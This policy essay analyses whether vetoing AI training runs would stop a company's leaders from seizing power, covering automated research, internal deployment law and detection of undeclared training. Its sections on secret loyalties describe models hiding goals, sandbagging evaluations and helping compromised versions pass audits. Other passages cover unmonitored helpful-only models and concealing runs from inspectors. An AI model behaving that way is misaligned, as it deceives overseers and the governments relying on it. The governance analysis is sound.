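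For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per unit of output. If its developer spends 10^14 instead, the model might perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the law count the extra inference as training. They doubt that many developers would use this method to avoid the threshold, because it makes each request so much more expensive. That is a good argument about a commercial service with millions of users, but a chief executive who wants to break into one particular network needs only one good answer and can afford to pay a thousand times the usual price for it.

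Extra inference probably keeps helping for longer in coding and mathematics, because software can check the answers. If a model writes a thousand programs and only one works, running tests can identify it. The same is true of much of hacking. A company can't test in advance which of a thousand political strategies would succeed, so extra inference probably helps less there.

These exchange rates come from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, and Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure them. The rates also predate models trained to reason at length. Those models already use a lot of inference by default, so a company can't expect the full gain on top of their normal performance.

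The extra compute reduces the number of copies as well. The table applies the estimates to the illustrative cluster.

| Use of the cluster | Copies if inference uses the chips as well as training | Copies if it uses them a fifth as well |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inference, just after training | 208,000 | 42,000 |
| Normal inference, after capacity grows 4.6 times | 958,000 | 192,000 |
| 100 times more compute per answer | 2,080 | 420 |
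| 1,000 times more compute per answer | 208 | 42 |

A company can therefore run many copies of a model at its usual level or a few copies that perform well above it, and it can switch between the two from hour to hour.

A company can also use an existing model to train its successors with less compute. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods need up to ten times less compute for comparable ability. Adding untrained parameters to a finished model and training the enlarged version saves 20 to 76% of the compute. A veto might cover such runs, depending on how lawmakers define a new training run, but the company would still have an advantage from the training it has already done.

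### How much of the company's work AI already does

Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors. By mid-2026, its model Claude was writing most of the company's code. The technology site The Decoder put the share at over 90%, while The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Writing code is only part of research. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work.

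Claude has also got better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Models can now finish much longer tasks alone, too. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, according to the measure cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

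But more code doesn't speed up research to the same extent. In an example from the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, of the testing organisation METR, half the work on a project is coding and nothing else can go faster, so even instant coding only doubles the pace. The other half might be choosing ideas or waiting for experiments. By mid-2026, Anthropic often had to wait for people to review the code, according to The Decoder. A leader who wanted to hide something could drop the review, which would speed up the work and remove the people most likely to notice.

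Outside evidence also comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

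The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, similarly finds that knowledge of automated research across the industry depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

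METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This matters for a training veto because if AI workers find better algorithms, a limit on FLOP restrains the company less every month, although the company still has to train a new model to benefit from most of those discoveries.

### From an AI workforce to political power

A large AI workforce helps a company's leaders seize power only if the models do what they ask. Commercial models refuse many harmful requests and might refuse to help plan a coup. But employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards, as Forethought points out. A chief executive could demand to use these versions without monitoring, perhaps by saying it would speed up work. This would require no new training, because the versions already exist.

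Existing models have shown considerable skill at hacking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering security patches that had not yet reached users. A company with stronger models and thousands of copies could look for similar flaws in the software that courts, ministries and newspapers use. It might read prosecutors' messages to learn of an unannounced investigation, or cut off a ministry's communications during a disputed election. Such attacks would need fewer human accomplices than before. They would not put the company in charge of a country, but they could keep other people from organising against it for a few decisive days.

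The workforce could also provide political strategy. Forethought expects advanced AI to find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. With 42,000 copies, a company could assign 78 to each of the 535 members of the US Congress, to study the member's votes, donors and private worries and plan how to approach everyone the member listens to. Lobbyists already do this work, but they cost far more and some talk to journalists.

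It is much less certain that this would work. According to Epoch AI, people's ability to spot AI-generated images has fallen from about 71% for early models to 54% for those released since 2025, which is close to chance. That is evidence that a company could fabricate a convincing photograph, but not that the photograph would change an election, particularly if voters learn to distrust photographs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself has warned of tailored manipulation campaigns in a scenario where companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

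A company could also become too important for the state to confront. Forethought argues that very advanced AI could bring in trillions of dollars and replace most human workers. Frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, since training is extremely expensive and each additional customer costs little to serve. The leading company could use its money to buy more chips or to lobby for restrictions on its competitors. If banks, hospitals and the tax office all depended on one company's models, the company could respond to a court ruling against it by threatening to suspend its services, and the government might not enforce the ruling. Strikes would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

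This process can start with existing models, because they earn money through inference. But it is slow and visible, so a government could respond by buying from several suppliers long before it became dependent on one.

### Secret loyalties in systems sold to governments and armies

A model with a secret loyalty would let a company gain influence over institutions that believe they control their own AI. The model could serve a chief executive who had no formal role there.

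The company would first have to create the loyalty. When Forethought examined the question in April 2025, developers could already train a model to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Training a prominent model to do this also took so much technical work that a chief executive could hardly have arranged it unnoticed. Automation removes some of this protection, because few people will follow the details of how the company trains its models.

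Adding the loyalty requires some training, but perhaps very little. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data, mostly adjusts abilities that a model already has, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. They found that it significantly improves general performance only once it uses around 14% of the original training compute, so they recommend that regulators count it above 15%. That threshold is sensible for a rule about capabilities, but a company could change a model's loyalties without making it more capable, and so with far less training than regulators would count.

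The buyer would test the system, and the result would depend partly on whether the buyer or the company had the better AI. Forethought thinks detection methods may improve as fast as methods of concealment. Auditors could still fail if their own models are weaker than the company's, or if the company doesn't let them see the system's internal workings and training data. A company that is far ahead may be both the main supplier to the armed forces and the only organisation with the expertise to check the product.

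Tests at the time of purchase may also come too late, because models inside the company that were already secretly loyal could work hard to help the military version pass. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation so that outsiders underestimated it. In a ministry, it might give slightly worse advice to the chief executive's opponents than to everyone else. This would be very hard to prove, since honest advisers often give bad advice too.

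All of this is a forecast, and the small "sleeper agent" experiments support only its first step. They show that a model can hide a goal, but not that the goal would survive several generations of models and a military buyer's scrutiny.

### A company without an army

One objection is that a company has no soldiers. A state can send police to arrest the chief executive and cut off the electricity to a data centre, and no plan an AI came up with would stop them.

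Part of the reply is Forethought's observation that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. History supports this on troop numbers, but those battalions belonged to the state's own army. Their commanders had rank and personal connections, and officers elsewhere often waited to see who would win. A company that took over a few hundred military robots would have none of that standing, and the rest of the army might unite against it. Forethought also notes that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

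The researchers describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The robots' command structure might place one person's orders above the law, the robots might be secretly loyal to someone, a plotter might hack them, or a plotter might build a robot army in secret. The first three only work if the armed forces have already deployed robots that can fight without people. In April 2025, Forethought judged that existing systems were neither autonomous nor widespread enough for a coup by hacking. A secret army wouldn't depend on the state's robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run. Mass production could bring that below $1, but it is hard to hide.

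Another reply is that a company may only need to escape the control of courts and elected governments, not defeat the army. It could do this if the people who command the police decide not to use them against it. They might depend on the company's services, fear what it knows about them, or owe it their election. The company could also support a faction that already has soldiers, and supply it with planning and propaganda. Relying on human allies is more plausible with today's models than building a private robot army, but allies can change their minds or betray the plan.

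The objection therefore works against the idea that a company acting alone could suddenly seize power with the AI of 2026. It is weaker against the idea that the state could gradually lose control, and it will weaken further if armies replace soldiers with machines.

### Whether existing models are strong enough

If existing models are too weak for any of this, a company that wants to seize power has to train better ones, so a veto on training the next generation would still stop it. Forethought's own argument gives this view some support, because the AI it describes surpasses the best human experts in several fields.

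In its more recent *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review is useful because METR saw a private version of the company's report and other internal data. But METR examined the danger from automated research and didn't test what a chief executive could do with thousands of unrestricted copies. The models have also improved since then. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

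Rivals may also have models nearly as good. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A government or a newspaper could use an open-weight model to find the flaws in its own software before somebody else does. Epoch AI's polls also found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident between June and September, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but a targeted attack on a court or ministry would hardly appear in a poll of the public.

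The comparison with rivals has two weaknesses. It uses models that the public can test, but companies use new models internally for months before release, so the real gap may be larger. It also ignores how many copies each side can run, and someone with 40,000 copies has more power than someone with 400 copies of an equally capable model. Much of the world's compute is outside the top companies, and defenders can pool their resources, but only if they recognise the threat and cooperate.

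Today's models look insufficient for a company to overpower a major state by itself. They look more useful for slower routes to power, such as building up economic weight or doing the research that makes the next model cheap to train. A veto on the next generation would therefore still matter, though less each year, because a company can keep buying chips and improving the software around its old models. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

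The date when the veto starts matters as much as its threshold. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some company's existing models would be enough for a power grab. Then the probability that the veto covers the dangerous activity is at most 70%, and that limit falls each time the government approves a stronger model. To keep the limit high, the government would have to refuse a training run while the existing models still seemed safe, when it would have the least evidence to justify refusing.

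## Which rules reach AI used only inside the company

A training veto does not cover finished models, so any legal limit on what a company does with them has to come from rules about use. Most of those rules apply when a company sells or releases a model, so they do not cover a model it uses only internally. Companies use their strongest models only internally for the first weeks or months.

### Why the strongest models start inside

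OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch in 2023. The period may have been shorter for GPT-5. METR had the model for three weeks before its release, though OpenAI's staff may have used it for longer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on April 7.

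Anthropic used the model internally during those weeks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's statements that staff used the model widely in the later stages of its own development, and that it made them four times as productive on average.

Developers delay releases partly for safety, so they can test a model and fix the problems they find. But they also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal. Apollo Research points out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to its owner than to any customer. Selling access would also give competitors the same help. Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a superintelligence, which implies that it will keep every earlier model to itself.

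Definitions of internal deployment differ. Apollo counts only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Delaney and colleagues also count a public model if the company's own version has fewer safeguards or wider access to the company's computers. The broader definition fits the threat of a power grab better, because a chief executive might use last year's public model with its refusals removed.

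### How a company could gain power unnoticed

In Apollo's scenario from April 2025, companies release less and less while each internal model helps build the next. Eventually one company has enough power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

Apollo offers arguments and some evidence for the early steps. The best systems must exist inside a company before they exist anywhere else. Companies were already automating parts of their work, and AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. Apollo predicts that companies will release less because a firm that could turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions might earn more from their discoveries than from selling access. It acknowledged that public evidence for this trend was limited. Anthropic has since withheld Mythos Preview from the public but has kept releasing very capable models,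 including Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Other steps in the scenario are assumptions. One is that AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capabilities. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was in 2025, but a doubling of pace is still well short of an explosion. Apollo also assumes that no governance measures are in place. It called its picture of internal models with weaker safeguards speculative, but that picture now has better support because, according to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview describes "helpful-only" versions of the model.

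The step from better AI to political power is the least certain, and Apollo says only that it is possible. A company would also find it somewhat hard to gain power in secret. It would attract attention if it built factories, paid for political campaigns or grew rich by selling services, but it could stay hidden for longer if it used its models mainly for research, hacking or financial trading.

Lawmakers can also do more about secrecy than about any other part of the scenario. If officials knew what a company's internal models could do and who was using them, the company could still build up power, but hiding it would be harder.

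### What the laws require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three kinds of gap in the frontier AI laws and bills of 2025. A law may be unclear about whether it covers internal use. It may require assessments at fixed points, although internal systems change continuously. And regulators may not know which systems exist, because internal systems have no customers, reviews or press coverage to draw their attention.

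| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings internal use within the law | Putting an AI system into service "for own use in the Union"; disputed for general-purpose models | Catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of frontier models | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
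| Main exemption or unclear term | Scientific research; development before deployment; some "purely internal processes" | No definition of "extensively" in the duty to review safeguards before extensive internal use | The same |
| What officials receive regularly | A high-level safety framework, and a detailed report once a model is on the market | A confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months | The same, plus registration of the developer every two years |
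| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |

The EU AI Act is not explicit about whether it covers internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act covers it for the most part. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system for the company's own use. A system means a model and the software, tools and permissions that let it act.

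The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, begin when a company places them on the market, and a model that never leaves the company doesn't seem to meet that condition. Pistillo argues that such a model can still be covered, based on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Under this recital, a model counts as being on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can't do much AI research without access to code, data and chips, so a company that automates its research will almost always have built such a system.

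Kwon and Casper accept this reading, but the same recital contains an exemption. The duties don't apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Research on the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover it. A chief executive's private political project is not essential to any product, so the exemption would depend on whether the project affected anyone's rights. Breaking into a prosecutor's email certainly would, but a company that did this would be very unlikely to tell the regulator.

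A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. If this included all AI research, a company could automate its entire laboratory outside the law. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently from scientific research. For the boundary, Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it. A system that improves the company's products or speeds up their training would fall outside the exemption.

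Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, a company couldn't rely on the exemption for months of internal use just because the model was unreleased. But they describe the Act's key boundaries as untested, and a company with good lawyers could contest each of these readings.

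Geography may limit the Act more than its exemptions do. The Act can apply to an American company whose staff in Europe use an internal system or its output. But if the company ran a secret project in California, kept the results there and did nothing that affected people in Europe, European officials would have little basis for acting, even on Pistillo's reading.

Officials might not learn much about a covered model either. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to describe its use in developing other models. That description goes in a detailed report due when the model is placed on the market. If a model is used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. How much officials learn could therefore depend on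 what counts as placing a model on the market, which is disputed.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are clearer because both mention internal use. They require large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from it, and to review their safeguards before using a frontier model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could therefore decide that its own use is not extensive.

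Quarterly summaries also leave long gaps between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria. The next summary will describe the risk in the company's words, without the underlying test results, and neither state can independently verify it. The laws require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it but, as Delaney and colleagues note, set no minimum standard for the plan.

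Reports from employees might fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who helped a chief executive with a political project might not. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, though its registration requirement at least gives New York a list of companies to watch.

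The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had something worth examining, and the bill's ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal system for years without being caught, unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

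These state laws were written mainly with accidents and loss of control in mind. Both give the same example of internal risk, a model that circumvents oversight. But a model that helps its owner seize power may not circumvent oversight, because it is following instructions from the person in charge.

Kwon and Casper's comparison describes the law in January 2026. In April, Delaney and colleagues still found the Californian and New York provisions substantially identical. If Congress passed the Senate draft of September 2026, it would override state AI laws, including these two. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei has argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

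### Waiting periods before internal use

None of these duties requires a company to get permission before it uses a model internally. A government could instead control the start of internal use, much as a training veto controls the start of a training run.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would do this for one kind of use, research on more capable models. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would trigger a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to check that the company kept to it.

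Anthropic's 14-day trial has a similar trigger, a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The commitment is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models qualify, and the published wording doesn't mention an outside checker. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already run a shorter procedure of this kind, a 24-hour review that included checks for deliberate underperformance on dangerous tasks.

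The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, and calls even that optimistic. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

Lifland is more positive, and has estimates of how much delay each measure would cause.

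| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also recently postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. In Lifland's model, a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while training is on hold. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

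These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they compare a single postponement with waits that recur for every new model. But they suggest that delaying a new model's use in research may slow a company more than a longer delay to its training, which is a weakness of a veto that only postpones training runs. A veto that refused the run outright would not have this weakness, because there would be no new model to use.

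The wait would affect a power grab only indirectly. Amodei proposed it to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human understanding, where the danger is mainly that humans lose control of AI. During the wait, a chief executive could still use the new model for hacking, lobbying or political strategy, and the previous model for research.

A waiting period before internal use also wouldn't necessarily close the gap between companies. Suppose a leading company finishes a model 60 days before its nearest rival finishes an equally good one, and both have to wait 90 days. The leader can use its model for research from day 90 and the rival from day 150, so the leader is still 60 days ahead. But if the wait makes AI research accelerate more slowly, the same lead produces a smaller difference in capability. The rival and the government also have 90 days to respond, if they know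 the model exists.

The effect of the wait would depend heavily on how its trigger is worded. Lifland generously assumed that the wait applied to each incremental improvement. If it applied only to large jumps, a company could improve its internal model every week without ever making a change big enough to trigger it. Kwon and Casper found the same problem in the quarterly reports.

### Reports and limits on internal use

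Reporting rules could cover more kinds of internal use than a waiting period, though they don't stop any of them. Under the IAPS guide, a company would report on an internal system if it posed a higher risk than anything the company had released. For example, the system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or be trained with a new method that made its goals harder to check. The company would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that using the system is acceptably safe. If a change seriously undermined that argument, the company would send regulators a full update within 14 days. Otherwise it would send them a report every three months.

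Delaney and colleagues want each report to cover both the danger of AI misbehaving on its own and the danger of insiders misusing it. For each, the company would discuss means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about insiders would include how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors them and how often they break security rules. The company would send this part to the regulator confidentially so that malicious employees couldn't use it as a guide.

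The section on insiders is directly relevant to power grabs because an insider could use a model for a cyberattack or tamper with the training of its successors. The company writes the report itself, which works well enough when it wants to catch a rogue engineer, but a chief executive seeking power can influence what the report contains. Also, a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, would not by itself trigger a new report. That is sensible for routine changes, but a new prompt may be enough to turn a research assistant into a political strategist.

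Charnock and colleagues, who list concentration of power within AI companies among their concerns, suggest disclosures that would help fill this gap. Companies would state who can use internal models, including the approximate number of employees and their seniority. They would report which uses they prohibit, how long models work without human direction, and what share of internal inference goes to internal models. If a few executives gained exclusive access while that share rose sharply, an official would have reason to ask questions. The figures could not show what the executives were doing. Charnock and colleagues would restrict the most sensitive figures to the company, its auditors and the regulator.

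The strongest measure is in Amodei's outline, which would let the government block an internal deployment. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because no one can measure these risks well. A power grab would be even harder to judge, because officials would have to assess the people in control as well as the model.

A limit on the amount of use would avoid some of these judgements. Kwon and Casper mention a cap on cumulative inference compute, the total computing a company could use to run a model before it had to meet legal requirements. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate a token, so under a cap of 10^24 FLOP the company could generate 5 × 10^11 tokens before it needed approval. At 50 tokens per second each, 42,000 copies would reach the cap in less than three days, and 4,000 copies in about four weeks.

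This kind of cap would apply to political strategy and hacking as much as to AI research, so a company could not escape it by relabeling its work. It would therefore restrict power grabs more directly than a waiting period for research would. Officials would need access to the company's computing records to check compliance. Safety testing would use up part of the allowance, and small projects could still stay under the cap. A hundred copies of an AI could work around the clock for about three years before reaching it, which is ample time to look for a way into one ministry's network.

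## Whether a company can train a large model without declaring it

A training veto works only if the government knows about a run in time to refuse it. A company might leave a run out of its reports (an undeclared run) or report it as something else, such as inference for customers or several smaller runs (a disguised run). Inspectors may find a secret data centre by its size and power use. To expose a disguised run, they have to work out what the chips at a known site are computing.

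### What counts as one run

The law first has to define where a training run begins and ends. A developer may pre-train a model, post-train it in several stages, and then train the same weights again a few months later to produce an upgrade. If each stage counted separately, a company could build a very large model without any single run crossing the threshold.

California and the EU therefore add the stages together. SB 53 counts the compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU counts all compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). If a company distils a small model from a large one, the EU also counts the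 large model's compute under its guidelines when deciding whether the Act's general-purpose rules apply (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then upgrades it every three months, using another 10^25 each time. The third upgrade would take the total past the threshold, so the company would need approval before starting it. None of the upgrades would be large enough to count under the separate fine-tuning threshold in California's rejected SB 1047.

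Adding up all the compute used to train a model also has a drawback, because once the total passes the threshold, even a small safety fix needs approval. A government could avoid this by approving a compute budget for each model and requiring a new application only when the company wants to exceed it. But training a secret loyalty into a model might take so little compute that it would fit within any reasonable budget.

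The totals are estimates. The EU guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30%, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer can work from the model's architecture, as in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second per chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, a company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. The EU's 30% margin matters near a threshold, because a run reported as 8 × 10^25 FLOP might really be 1.04 × 10^26. A regulator who accepted that margin would have to require approval from about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP to be sure of covering every run above 10^26.

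Reinforcement learning makes the counting harder because it mixes inference with training. The model generates answers, which is inference. Software or another model scores them, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common version, an earlier copy of the model also processes each answer, so that the software can check how far the new model has moved from the old one. If N is the number of parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, the comparison another 2N and the training itself 6N, so roughly 40% of the arithmetic is inference. If the chips generate answers only a fifth as efficiently as they train, generation alone takes more than half of their time.

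The proportions vary from run to run. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that the total computation depends strongly on the length of the answers, and that a method that taught the model to answer more concisely soon took less time per step than ordinary reinforcement learning. Under the EU method, developers count some of the inference as training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, lists 32 chips used only to run an AI judge that scored answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

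The right treatment is less clear when a company serves customers and later trains on the conversations. The chips run the same computation whether or not the company keeps the output for training. To decide whether to count this inference as part of a training run, an inspector would need records of where the output went.

A veto also needs the figures earlier than current laws require. Companies must notify the EU within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or they expect it to (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). SB 53 covers developers who have "initiated the training" of a frontier model (Mayer Brown, 2025). Under a veto, the company would have to state the planned total before training starts, and inspectors would compare it with what the chips later did.

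### What inspectors can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to the problem. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is genuine and follows the rules, that nothing else runs in the known data centres, and that no large data centres are hidden. A violator would try to get around the weakest of these checks, so the system is only as strong as that one. The paper is mainly about agreements between states, but its methods could also apply to a company.

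| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips a company has, and so the most it could compute | What the chips are doing |
| Re-running part of the declared work | That the declared work took place as described | That no other work took place |
| Power meter at the site | A rhythm typical of training, and a loose limit on total computation | Which model is in training, or why |
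| Readings from the chips | Whether a chip is probably training | Anything reliable, if the company can falsify the readings |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing | Work in data centres that the company owns |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans, purposes and hidden sites | Anything known only to people who stay silent |

Compute accounting starts with a chip registry, a list of who holds which chips. Inspectors calculate the most computation a company's chips could have done and subtract the work the company can explain. If they can account for 90% of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example, the other 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If a company had a million chips, the same unexplained tenth could reach that total in 29 days. The accounting therefore has to become more precise as companies buy more chips.

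A registry can miss chips, but in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers it impossible to hide a frontier data centre from grid operators and satellites. A developer could instead spread a run over many small sites, at about three times the cost for a run of 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and limits on unregistered hardware.

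Inspectors can check that declared training is genuine by repeating part of it. The company saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training, together with the data and code it used. An inspector picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, runs the same data through the same code and compares the result with the next saved copy. If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60).

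Inspectors would need their own secure cluster for this. They would also need better ways to recognise data and code designed to pass the check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, could reveal differences between the declared and the actual work, but in 2025 designing suitable taps and analysing their data were also open problems.

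### Recognising training from a site's power use

High power use alone isn't enough to identify training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look much the same. But when many chips train a model together, their power use also rises and falls about once a second, because they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Inference for many users has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

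In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could find this rhythm with a meter on a site's electricity supply. They simulated 200 five-minute recordings from data centres with a large training run and 200 from data centres running inference instead. Both sets included smaller training jobs in the background.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, for instance when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering signal. Their software divides each recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how far the signal at each of 23 frequencies stands out from the rest of its frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

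score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training rhythm gets a high score even if it drifts slowly. Random fluctuations score poorly because following them means jumping between distant frequencies.

The researchers set the alarm to go off for 1% of the recordings without a large training run. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their test caught every run with up to moderate drift and 96% of the runs with the most drift. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

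They then tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings in total, and still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. A variant they tested separately was the most successful, hiding the run in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day they caught 87% of the runs that used it.

This concealment also increased the compute the researchers needed to train a small language model to the same quality, by 93%. Another form increased it by 267%, and the researchers detected within six hours every run that used it. If the 93% increase held for large models, a company would need about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that normally takes 10^26. That is far from certain, because the test model had only 30 million parameters.

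### False alarms

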